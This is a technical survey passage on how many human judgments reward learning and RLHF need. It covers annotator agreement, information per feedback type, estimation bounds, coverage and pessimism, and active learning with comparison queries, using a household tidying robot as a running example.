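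Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons. They too kept the three closest answers to each comparison, and they dropped comparisons on which even those three differed widely. The kappa therefore measures agreement in the filtered data and doesn't show how reliable a single new answer would be. The dataset also took far more than 40,476 judgments, since the three retained answers per comparison alone total more than 121,000.

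### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Repeating a question helps only if the errors vary. Angluin and colleagues call an error persistent if the same question always gets the same wrong answer, so the learner has to detect it by asking related questions. Gu and Xu describe a similar limit in sorting, where no method can reliably put a long list in exactly the right order if the learner may compare each pair only once and every answer has some chance of being wrong. Earlier researchers showed that with error rates below 1 in 16, a learner can still place every item close to its correct position.

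Human errors can also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent annotators from existing human feedback data. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is systematic, because random errors would tend to cancel in the averages. Consistency doesn't guarantee validity either. In their example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would give the same answers each week without judging helpfulness as intended.

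The minimum of log₂ M doesn't apply to a teacher who knows the target, because the choice of examples also carries information. Choosing which of 1,000 volume settings to show can convey up to about 10 bits, and the label can add one more. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, a teacher who knew both the weights and what the robot had already learned needed about 0.8 comparisons per feature, half as many as when the robot chose the comparisons itself.

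### How much each kind of answer can carry

An answer with k possible values can carry up to log₂ k bits. A comparison has two possible answers, so it can carry up to one bit. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits. The table shows these limits and the fewest reliable answers of each kind that could locate the robot's weights to within 0.1 radian. The six-step comparison uses Wang and colleagues' scale, which runs from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. The ten-point rating comes from *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*.

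| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Most bits | Minimum for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two | 2 | 1 | 33 |
| Choice of the best of four | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| Six-step comparison | 6 | 2.6 | 13 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Written correction, one of 1,000 plausible ones | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Ranking of ten | 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 2 |

Real answers usually carry less than the maximum, which they reach only when every possible answer is equally likely and people make no errors. If the robot can predict a comparison with 90% confidence, even a reliable answer carries only 0.47 bits on average. A person who can only distinguish good, middling and bad conveys at most 1.6 bits on a ten-point scale. People also use scales differently. Wang and colleagues noticed that annotators from one company mostly gave firm verdicts while those from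 another tended to hedge, and suggested that the companies' training may be part of the reason.

A ranking of ten responses contains 45 pairwise comparisons, but many of them follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, the comparison between A and C adds no information. Counting the ranking as 45 independent judgments would give 45 bits, about twice the most a ranking of ten can provide.

Developers sometimes ask for the best of N responses and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger N widens the gap in reward between the two, which makes each pair more decisive but leaves fewer comparisons between middling responses. They recommend a large N when human labels are scarce, and a smaller one when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the main cost.

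Written feedback can convey much more information than a comparison, since people can choose among an enormous number of sentences. A household could write "Be quieter, even if it takes longer, but never after nine", which covers several features and a condition that no single comparison would reveal. Converting the words into a reward is difficult, however. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off between rich and efficient feedback. Comparisons are quick but don't show how strongly people feel, corrections take effort and skill, and imprecise speech and cultural differences complicate learning from language.

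The time each answer takes also matters. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that written feedback takes labelers about three times as long as a preference, so it saves time only if the learner can extract more than three times as much information from it. *Beyond Labels* (2026) estimated the information gained per unit of time when people judged the sentiment of words. Ranking ten words was best when response times were fitted to human experiments, but choosing between two words was best under a different assumption about response times.

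## Estimating the count when comparisons are collected at random

Developers usually collect all their comparisons first and fit a reward model afterwards, so early answers can't guide later questions. The minimum of 33 answers for the tidying robot assumed well-chosen questions and reliable answers. If the pairs are random and the household's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the robot needs about 2,000 answers.

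### Fitting the weights

The standard method is maximum likelihood. The robot chooses the weight vector w that gives the largest product of Bradley–Terry probabilities over all the answers it received.

The more predictable an answer is, the less information it provides. If the household prefers A with probability p, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.007 when p is 99.3%. The information in any one direction also depends on how far x, the difference in features between the two behaviors, extends in that direction.

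Suppose every x has length 1 and points in a random direction. An average comparison then contributes 0.0177 units of information in each of the nine directions in which the robot's estimate can be off. The large-sample formula for maximum likelihood gives

mean squared angle ≈ 9 / (0.0177 × B² × n) ≈ 20 / n.

With B = 5, the typical error falls to 0.1 radian after about 2,000 comparisons, and it takes about 3,800 to have a 95% chance of being that close. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 radian quadruples both figures, but the minimum number of comparisons for reliable answers rises only from 33 to 42.

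### The general bound

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound for any fixed dataset. If ŵ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| d | Number of features | 10 |
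| n | Number of comparisons | To be found |
| δ | Chance that the bound fails | 0.05, say |
| Σ | Data covariance, the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons | Depends on the pairs |
| B | Largest possible length of w | 5 |
| L | Largest possible length of one behavior's features | 0.5, so that differences have length at most 1 |
| γ | 1 / (2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)), the value of p(1 − p) for the most one-sided pair | About 1/150 |
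| λ | A small number that keeps the measure of error positive in every direction | 0 if the data vary in every direction |
| C | A constant that is the same for every problem | Not specified |

With λ = 0, the square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs in the dataset. This error shrinks in proportion to d/n, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can beat that rate by more than a constant factor. A similar limit applies when the learner chooses its questions but the answers are noisy.

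The bound is more useful for showing how the count grows than for estimating the count itself. It treats every comparison as if it were as one-sided as possible, so it contains a factor 1/γ² of about 22,600. Replacing γ with 0.17, the average of p(1 − p) over the robot's random pairs, would reduce that factor to about 35.

The d/n rate also applies to predictions on pairs like those in the dataset, but the error in the weights can grow faster with d. With 20 features instead of 10, the robot would need about 7,500 comparisons, nearly four times as many. It has about twice as many weights to estimate, and because x still has length 1, each comparison provides about half as much information about each weight.

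### What the data never vary

A dataset covers a direction if it includes comparisons whose options differ in that direction. In the home with nothing breakable, the options never differ in breakage, so the average prediction error can fall to zero while the estimated breakage weight is completely wrong. If the options differ in breakage in only one comparison out of 100, the robot needs roughly 100 times as many comparisons to learn that weight as it would if they differed in every comparison.

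Features that vary only together cause the same problem. Suppose the quieter of two behaviors is always slower by a fixed amount. The answers determine only one combination of the weights on noise and time, so the robot can't tell whether the household likes quiet or merely tolerates slowness. As Liu and colleagues put it, comparisons identify only the directions that affect reward differences. More comparisons of the same kind don't help separate the two weights, but a single comparison between equally quiet behaviors that differ in speed starts to.

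### When the best fit gives a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which plain maximum likelihood fails at every sample size. It has four actions, which we can think of as cleaning routines. Moving the furniture has a true weight of −1 and dusting has a true weight of 0.1.

| Routine | Moves furniture | Dusts | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
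| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The household compares A with B in n − 1 of its n answers, and B with C in the other. The comparisons of A with B reveal the weight on dusting, and the comparison of B with C reveals the weight on moving furniture. The household prefers C to B by only 1 unit of reward, so there is a 27% chance that its single answer about them favors B.

If that happens, maximum likelihood assigns a positive weight to moving furniture, because no other answer contradicts it. The robot then chooses A or B and loses at least 1 unit compared with D. This has a 27% chance of happening whether n is 10 or 10 million. The average prediction error still goes to zero as n grows, because only one comparison in n involves the furniture.

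The researchers' alternative is pessimistic maximum likelihood. The robot keeps every set of weights that lies within the error bound of its estimate. It scores each routine by the lowest reward that any of these sets would give it, measured relative to a reference behavior, and picks the routine with the highest score. With C as the reference, D's score depends only on dusting, which the robot has many answers about. A and B also depend on the furniture, so they score poorly. With enough data, the robot chooses D, although D never appeared in a comparison.

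The pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most a constant times the error bound times a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is large when the best policy differs from the reference in a direction in which the data rarely vary. In the example it is close to 1, so the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy improved as data accumulated and the plain one did not. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if the coefficient can be as large as Λ, no method can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times Λ√(d/n).

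However, pessimism protects the household only if the reference is itself acceptable. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends using the most common set of features in the data as the reference. Here, that set belongs to routine B. Relative to B, leaving the furniture alone is the untested option, so the coverage coefficient grows like √n and cancels the benefit of more data. The pessimistic robot then moves the furniture every time.

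### Why a penalty can replace pessimism

RLHF usually penalizes a policy for drifting from the starting model, which Zhu and colleagues consider a practical form of pessimism. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that plain maximum likelihood is enough when this penalty is used. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalized policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor between exp(−η) and exp(η), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. With η = 1, an overrated response can become at most 2.7 times as likely, which keeps it from dominating the policy.

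Their guarantee for the Bradley–Terry model needs

n ≥ 6η exp(2η + 1) · K · log(M/δ) / ε

comparisons, where M is the number of candidate reward functions and K is a coverage coefficient that compares how often pairs of responses occur under the starting model and in the data. The count grows as 1/ε, while without the penalty it grows as 1/ε². For a million candidates, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and perfect coverage (K = 1), the formula gives about 20,000 comparisons at η = 1 and 3.3 million at η = 3.

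This doesn't contradict the furniture example, because routine D never appears in that dataset, which makes K infinite. The tolerance also has a different meaning, since it measures the distance from the best penalized policy, which may earn much less reward than the best policy overall.

The need for coverage is hard to avoid because people can't compare responses that the model never produces. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier proofs in which the starting model almost never produces the best response. If that response appears once in 10,000 samples, a learner needs around 10,000 samples before anyone can judge it. The paper adds a lower bound for every method that relies on comparisons of the starting model's responses.

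With good coverage, the count can grow much more slowly than 1/ε. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that for a fixed class of reward functions, under certain conditions, a policy that always picks the top-scoring response has an expected shortfall of at most a constant times exp(−cn) after n comparisons, so the count grows only as log(1/ε). Such a policy has no shortfall once it ranks the right response first, even if its reward estimates are inexact. But c depends on the class of reward functions, and if c is very small, the count can be very large even for a loose tolerance.

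### When few features matter

People may care about only a few of the features that a model computes. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) proves that if only k of d weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared prediction error from n comparisons falls from order d/n to order k log(d/k)/n. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which k features matter. If 92 of 2,048 features matter, k log(d/k) is about 285, so the rates suggest that about a seventh as many comparisons would give the same error, ignoring constants.

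One method reaches this rate by searching every possible set of k features, which is impossible at this size. The practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove that the squared error of this alternative shrinks as k log(d)/n if no small group of features overlaps too much with the others in the data. Without that condition, they guarantee only the square root of that rate, so halving the squared error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

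In tests on human preference data with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model that computes 2,048 features, the penalty raised accuracy on new comparisons by at least 3% when only the final layer was trained. The gain was 0.9% when the whole model was trained.

The fitted models kept about 4.5% of the features (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. Some increase is unsurprising because the researchers weakened the penalty as the data grew. But the sevenfold figure is based on the assumption that human preferences depend on a small, fixed number of features, which the experiment doesn't establish.

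### Rankings and best-of-N comparisons

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices, first of the best response among all K, then of the best among those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

Under this model, when the responses have nearly equal rewards, a ranking of K random responses carries as much information about the weights as 2(K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K) separate comparisons of random pairs. This is 3.8 comparisons for a ranking of four responses, which contains six pairs, and 12.3 for a ranking of nine, which contains 36.

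Developers can fit the whole ranking at once or, as with InstructGPT, split it into pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true weights, with squared error falling in proportion to d/n for d features and n rankings. With enough data, fitting the whole ranking is more accurate. In their simulations with three features, its advantage was larger when each ranking had nine items than when it had four. They assume that rankings stay short, since people struggle to rank many items, and cite a recommendation of at most seven.

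For best-of-N pairs, Pukdee and colleagues show that the learned reward gap between two responses grows in proportion to N, while coverage of comparisons between middling responses can shrink exponentially. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

This saves human effort only if someone can pick the best of 16 responses at a glance, as may be possible with images. The paper gives the number of comparisons needed as log₂ N, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would require 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 that N = 2 requires. A reward model picked the best responses in the experiment, so the experiment didn't measure human effort or mistakes.

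Large N can also reduce accuracy when data are plentiful. On synthetic data with 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as accurate as every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8. This reversal didn't appear with the language model, perhaps because the test pairs there depended less on middling comparisons.

Developers can also change which responses enter the pool. On a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues improved accuracy by including more low-scoring responses, and reduced it by including more high-scoring ones. They had predicted this, because a learner can best tell two responses apart when many others fall between them in quality.

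### Learning the environment without people

A robot that acts over many steps also has to learn what its actions do. It might discover by trying things out that a certain shelf wobbles, or that a door sticks. People only need to tell it how much they like the results, because it can't observe that itself.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a method with four steps:

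1. The robot explores without human help, learns how the environment responds, and records pairs of runs. For each pair, it picks two policies whose expected features differ most in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly.
2. People compare the runs in each pair.
3. The robot fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood.
4. It computes the policy that scores best under the fitted reward.

The robot picks all the pairs before it receives any answers, so people can judge them in parallel. It selects the pairs for coverage, which makes them better than random ones. It can also reuse the same runs to learn a different person's reward.

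For an environment with S states and A actions, Zhan and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one by Pacchiano and colleagues. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the length of the runs and the size limits on features and weights, the counts grow as follows:

| Method | Runs in the environment | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
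| Zhan and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

Here κ is a factor that grows with the largest total reward of a run. The earlier method requires human feedback on every run, including runs meant mainly to learn how the environment works. Separating feedback collection from learning the environment removes the S²Ad term from the number of human comparisons. In a home with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 features, that term is 100 million. Doubling the number of states would quadruple the term without changing the number of comparisons.

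The separation helps only when the reward is simpler than the environment. If the household might have an unrelated preference about every action in every state, each state-action pair needs its own feature. Then d equals S × A, and the number of human judgments needed grows with the size of the environment.

Longer tasks also need more human answers. The method allows different weights at every step. The full bound on human comparisons grows as the fifth power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the bound by 32 even if κ stays the same. Zhan and colleagues reduce the growth of κ by asking people to compare single actions instead of whole runs. But this assumes people can judge how well each action would turn out if the robot then behaved optimally.

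### When the reward is a neural network

All the counts in terms of d assume fixed features. When developers train the features along with the weights, d no longer has an obvious meaning. It could stand for the number of parameters, the width of the last layer or the dimension of the input.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, use the dimension of the input and assume only that the true reward is smooth. Their bound on a policy's shortfall decreases as

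n^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))),

where β measures how smooth the reward is and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly people prefer the best response to the alternatives. With 10 inputs and β = 2, halving the guaranteed shortfall takes about 128 times as many comparisons when α is close to 1, and about 2 million times as many when it is close to 0. Under the linear bound it takes four times as many. Language models have thousands of inputs, so smoothness alone can't explain why reward models learn from the datasets that developers actually use.

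Counting a network's parameters does not give a better estimate. Wu and colleagues' bound replaces d with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, that logarithm is about 11 billion, so even with η = 1 the bound is more than 10 trillion comparisons at a tolerance of 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term for parameters confined to a small enough region. The result holds only if the comparisons vary in every direction of parameter space, measured by how the predicted reward difference changes when each parameter changes slightly. But n comparisons can cover at most n directions, so a network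 with more parameters than comparisons can't meet this condition. A billion-parameter network would need at least a billion comparisons, while rm-static, a dataset for training reward models that Yao and colleagues used, has about 76,000.

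## Letting the learner choose questions when answers are reliable

Suppose the household never answers wrongly and the tidying robot can make up any pair of behaviors it likes. It can then find the direction of the weights to within 0.1 radian with 55 comparisons:

1. The robot asks about pairs that differ in only one feature, to learn whether the household wants more or less of it. Ten features take 10 comparisons.
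2. It finds the feature with the largest weight by trading a unit of one feature against a unit of another and keeping the one that matters more. This takes 9 comparisons.
3. It estimates each of the other nine weights as a fraction of the largest, using binary search. If time has the largest weight, it might ask, "Would you accept one more unit of noise to save half a unit of time?" Four answers narrow each fraction to a range 1/16 wide, which takes 36 comparisons in all.

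The midpoint of each range is off by at most 1/32, and the nine errors together rotate the estimated direction by at most 0.094 radian. Halving the tolerance ε takes one more answer for each of the nine fractions, so the number of answers grows with log(1/ε). The minimum, which is 33 answers at this tolerance, grows the same way. In other problems, letting the learner choose the questions saves far fewer answers, and sometimes none.

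### Why labels fail in two dimensions

Suppose the household labels behaviors one at a time, accepting a behavior if a weighted sum of its noise and duration is below some limit. On a chart of noise against duration, the acceptable behaviors lie on one side of a straight line, in a region called a half-plane. The robot doesn't know the line's slope or position.

*Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) gives an example in which choosing the questions is no better than passive learning. In it, m behaviors lie around a circle on the chart, and a straight line can cut off any one of them while leaving the others on the accepted side. Even if the household has accepted every behavior so far, it may reject one that the robot hasn't asked about, so the robot has to ask about all m to be sure. Allowing k mistakes only reduces the count to the order of m/k. With an error tolerance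 of ε, the robot needs on the order of 1/ε labels, the same order as passive learning.

*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) describes a method that needs few labels unless the household rejects almost nothing or almost everything. The robot asks about random behaviors until it has found one the household accepts and one it rejects. It then uses binary search to find the two places where the line crosses the circle. If the household rejects 200 of 1,000 behaviors, the random stage takes about 5 labels on average and the two searches take at most 20. If the household rejects only one, finding it takes about 500 labels on average.

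For any particular household, the random stage needs a fixed number of judgments, however small the tolerance. The lower bound of order 1/ε comes from choosing a more lopsided household for each smaller tolerance. *The true sample complexity of active learning* similarly shows that active learning often helps exponentially in the limit, even in problems where people had thought it useless.

The average number of labels needed can also be much lower than the worst case. Dasgupta proves that if every possible labeling of the circle is equally likely, the robot needs only on the order of log m labels on average. But if the household accepts exactly d of m behaviors in no particular pattern, where d is at least 2 and at most m/2, every method still needs at least m/8 labels on average.

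### Adding comparisons in the plane

The rejected behavior on the circle becomes easy to find if the household can also say which of two acceptable behaviors it prefers. Among the behaviors the household accepts, those next to the rejected one have the lowest rewards, so comparisons lead the robot toward the rejected one.

Kane and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that works for any n points in the plane. Each round has four steps:

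1. Draw 30 of the unlabeled points at random and ask for their labels.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the accepted point closest to the boundary, q, and the rejected point closest to it, v.
3. From q, draw the narrowest cone that contains all the other accepted points in the sample, and label everything inside it as accepted. Do the same from v for the rejected points.
4. Set aside the points that now have labels and repeat with the rest.

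The cones never produce a wrong label. Let p and s be sampled points on the two edges of the accepted cone. Any point x in the cone can be reached from q by moving some distance in the direction of p and some distance in the direction of s, so x = q + a(p − q) + b(s − q), where a and b are at least zero. Because the reward f is linear,

f(x) = f(q) + a(f(p) − f(q)) + b(f(s) − f(q)).

The comparisons showed that neither p nor s has a lower reward than q, so x doesn't either, and the household must accept it.

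The two cones depend on only six of the 30 sampled points. Kane and colleagues use this to show that each round has at least an even chance of labeling half of the remaining points. Halving the number of unlabeled points therefore takes at most two rounds on average, so the number of rounds grows with log n. A million points require about 20 halvings, or 40 rounds and 2,400 questions. For 1,000 points, the same calculation gives 1,200 questions, more than labeling every point directly would take.

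### Inference dimension

The algorithm works because, in any large enough set of points, the label of at least one point follows from the answers about the others. Kane and colleagues define the inference dimension as the smallest k for which this is true of any k points and any target in the class.

For cutoffs on a line, the inference dimension is 3, even with labels alone. Among any three volume settings, at least two have the same label. If two are acceptable, the quieter one's label follows from the louder one's, because anything quieter than an acceptable setting is also acceptable. If two are unacceptable, the louder one's label follows from the quieter one's in the same way. Two settings are not enough, because when the person accepts the quieter one and rejects the louder one, neither label determines the other.

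For half-planes, the inference dimension with labels alone is infinite, because any number of points can be placed on a circle so that no label follows from the others. Adding comparisons lowers it to 5. A simple argument shows that it is at most 7. Any seven points include four with the same label. Of these four, consider the one closest to the boundary. One of the other three always lies in the cone that has this point as its tip and the remaining two on its sides, so its label follows.

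Kane and colleagues prove two bounds for a class with inference dimension k:

- Some algorithm finds the labels of any n items with O(k log k · log n) questions on average.
- For some sets of about k items, every algorithm needs Ω(k) questions.

The upper bound uses random samples of 4k items. If we add one more random item to a sample, then as long as at least k items remain, the label of one of them follows from the others, so we can remove it and repeat. We can do this at least 3k + 1 times. The added item is equally likely to be any of the 4k + 1, so its label follows from the sample with probability at least 3/4. Labeling and sorting one sample therefore determines at least three quarters of the other labels on average. Repeating this on the items whose labels are still unknown gives the factor of log n.

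The lower bound holds because each label or comparison involves at most two items, so fewer than k/2 questions leave out at least one item. In the hardest sets, that item could have either label without changing any of the answers.

As a result, the number of questions for any class grows either with log(1/ε), if the inference dimension is finite, or at least as fast as 1/ε, if it is infinite. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, describe an earlier result of the same form for labels alone, based on the star number. This is the largest number of items for which the class contains one target and, for each item, another target that differs from it on that item but agrees on the others. The star number is 2 for cutoffs and infinite for half-planes.

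For most classes, log(1/ε) is also the best possible rate. In *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021) note that no learner can beat it whenever the number of clearly different alternatives grows as a power of 1/ε. They also show that a learner can reach this rate for half-planes while storing only a fixed number of points, however small the tolerance.

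### Where comparisons stop helping

With three features, the boundary is a plane instead of a line, and the accepted region is called a half-space. Kane and colleagues construct a set of n items in three dimensions for which a learner still needs Ω(n) questions, even if it can ask for both labels and comparisons.

Number the items from 1 to n and give item x the three features 8ˣ, x·8ˣ and x²·8ˣ. For each i, one possible reward function is

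fᵢ(x) = 8ˣ(2(x − i)² − 1),

which is a weighted sum of the three features. The part in parentheses is −1 for item i and positive for every other item, so this reward function rejects only item i. The factor 8ˣ grows so quickly that, of any two accepted items, the one with the higher number always has the higher reward. A comparison that doesn't involve item i therefore has the same answer whichever item the household rejects, and gives no hint about where to look. The learner has to include every item in some question, which takes at least n/2 questions.

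This construction requires extreme features, ranging from 8 to about 2 × 10⁹⁴ for 100 items. Kane and colleagues show that comparisons become useful again if the features have limited precision. They sort the accepted items by reward and list the differences in features between neighbors. If the features are whole numbers from 0 to N, a long enough list has more subsets than possible totals, so two different subsets must have the same total. Setting those totals equal and rearranging expresses one item as the lowest accepted item plus steps that never reduce the reward, so its label follows from the others.

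With ten features scored from 0 to 100, this argument gives an inference dimension of at most 300. This guarantees that about 540,000 questions are enough for a million behaviors and about 810,000 for a billion. The number of questions grows slowly with the number of behaviors, but the guarantee is only useful for enormous collections.

A margin has a similar effect. If η is the ratio between the smallest and largest distances from the boundary, the number of questions is of order d · log(1/η) · log n, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Reducing η from 1/100 to 1/10,000 only doubles this number. But the number still depends on d. Kane and colleagues also construct n items in n + 1 dimensions that have a large margin and still require Ω(n) questions.

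Typical data may be easier than these examples. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) uses an average version of inference dimension, based on the chance that a random sample contains no item whose label follows from the others. If this chance falls quickly enough as samples grow, the number of judgments needed with comparisons grows only logarithmically, even when the ordinary inference dimension is infinite. Earlier work found that this happens when not too many data points are far away or near any one boundary.

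### Choosing from a pool or inventing questions

In the problems above, the learner could ask only about items it was given, which theorists call a pool. Letting it invent items can reduce the number of labels it needs. Wang and Dughmi explain that learning a half-plane takes on the order of 1/ε labels from a pool but only log(1/ε) with invented points.

Suppose again that a line cuts off one of 1,000 points on a circle. On a much larger circle with the same center, the line cuts off almost half the points. The learner can find an accepted and a rejected point there with a few random questions, then use binary search to locate the line. If the learner can ask only about the original 1,000 points, it may have to ask about all of them.

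Letting the learner invent questions doesn't always help. Suppose a person accepts only temperatures between two unknown limits, which may be very close together. Until the learner finds an acceptable temperature, each rejection rules out only the temperature tested and some narrow ranges around it. Wang and Dughmi show that learning such an interval takes on the order of 1/ε labels, whether or not the learner can invent questions.

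Binary search works again if the person says "too hot" or "too cold" instead of just "no". Hopkins and colleagues' 2021 paper extends this to any number of features, each with its own acceptable range. The person names one feature that is out of range and says whether it is too high or too low. The number of judgments needed is then O(d log(1/ε)) for d features and a fixed failure probability.

For half-spaces with d features, labeling n points takes at least on the order of d log n questions. The best earlier method that used invented questions needed about d² log n. *Point Location and Active Learning* (2020) reduced this to the minimum, apart from factors of log d. But people may be unable to answer invented questions, as happened in Lang and Baum's experiment with handwritten digits.

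Knowing more about the boundary can make a pool sufficient. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the weights point in one of D known directions. For example, the household might reject behaviors because of a single feature, such as noise above some limit, and the robot might not know which feature or what limit. The robot could run a separate binary search for each feature, which takes on the order of D log n labels. Black and colleagues' algorithm instead uses each answer in all the searches at once. After a fixed number of questions, it either eliminates one of the directions or reduces the number of unlabeled items by a constant factor. It needs on the order of D + log n labels, which is the best possible. With ten directions and a million behaviors, ignoring constants, the separate searches take about 200 labels and the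 algorithm takes about 30.

### Which bound applies to the robot

When the robot asks which of two behaviors is better, the answer shows only whether w·x is positive, where x is the difference vector. The answer is therefore a half-space label for x, so the label-only results apply, and the number of questions needed depends on the available pairs. The results on comparisons don't apply, because the equivalent of a comparison here would be a question about strength of preference, such as "Do you prefer A to B more strongly than you prefer C to D?"

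The robot's problem is in one way easier than the half-planes above, because its boundary always passes through the origin, since a pair with no difference in features has no difference in reward. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009) showed that about d log(1/ε) labels are enough, instead of about d/ε, when the difference vectors point evenly in all directions. An error of 0.1 radian means the robot misjudges 0.1/π, or 3.2%, of such pairs. With that as ε, d/ε is about 310 and d log₂(1/ε) is about 50, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

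With three or more features, a bad pool of questions can remove this saving. Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 pairs of cleaning runs. In each pair, the first run puts away one more object, and the differences in noise and duration, plotted as points, lie on a circle. The household cares so much about tidiness that it prefers the first run in every pair, except perhaps one where that run is also much louder and slower. The robot may have to ask about all 1,000 pairs to find out whether there is an exception. This example has the same structure as the earlier circle of half-planes, which Dasgupta (2005) lifted into three dimensions in this way.

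If the robot can invent pairs of runs, about a dozen comparisons are enough. It asks about runs that put away the same number of objects, so the answers depend only on noise and duration. It then uses binary search to find which combination of the two the household dislikes most, and asks about the recorded pair closest to that combination. The robot doesn't need to invent these pairs if its recordings already include a few. If only a share τ of the recorded pairs are like this, it has to look through about 1/τ pairs to find one, but the search uses no human answers.

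Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, works out when a pool can do as well as invented questions for boundaries through the origin. It can if the difference vectors meet two conditions:

- No hyperplane through the origin contains a positive share of them.
- Every range of directions has a positive chance of appearing, counting each pair in both orders.

The robot can then replace an invented pair with a recorded one that points in nearly the same direction. The household's answer will be the same unless the invented pair was almost a tie. Sharma proves that the number of labels is

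O(d log³ d · log(d/(εδ))),

which is within a factor of about log³ d of the minimum. If either condition fails, some pools require on the order of 1/ε labels, however many pairs they contain. The 1,000 pairs above fail the second condition, because they include no two runs that are equally tidy. Real recordings could easily fail the first, since many pairs of runs break the same number of objects. Failing a condition doesn't always make a pool bad, but it removes the guarantee.

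Meeting the conditions can require an enormous pool of unlabeled pairs. In Sharma's method, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features, even when the directions are evenly spread. For the robot, covering every possible direction to within 0.1 radian would take at least 3.9 billion recorded pairs. Sharma also proves that with three or more features, no pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that meets the conditions.

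Asking for labels such as "acceptable" instead of comparisons makes this worse, because the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, any learner choosing from a pool of m unlabeled examples needs roughly d/(ε log m) labels. Passive learning needs about d/ε, so choosing from the pool helps little unless the pool is exponentially large in d. A learner that can invent its own questions avoids this limit.

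A robot that can simulate its own behavior can construct the pairs it needs, so 55 judgments can be enough if the household answers reliably. Developers of a language model usually choose among responses the model has produced, so the results for pools apply to them.

### Ranking many items

Sometimes the goal is to rank a fixed list of items instead of finding the weights. A list of 100 items has 100! possible orders, so sorting it takes at least 525 comparisons in general. If a few known features determine the order, most of those orders are impossible.

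*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) assumes that each item is a point with d known features and that people prefer items closer to some unknown ideal point. Rewards that are weighted sums of features are a special case. Under this assumption, the number of possible rankings of n items grows roughly as n²ᵈ instead of n!, so the minimum number of comparisons is of order d log n. For 100 items and ten features, the paper's formula for the number of rankings gives a minimum of about 100 comparisons.

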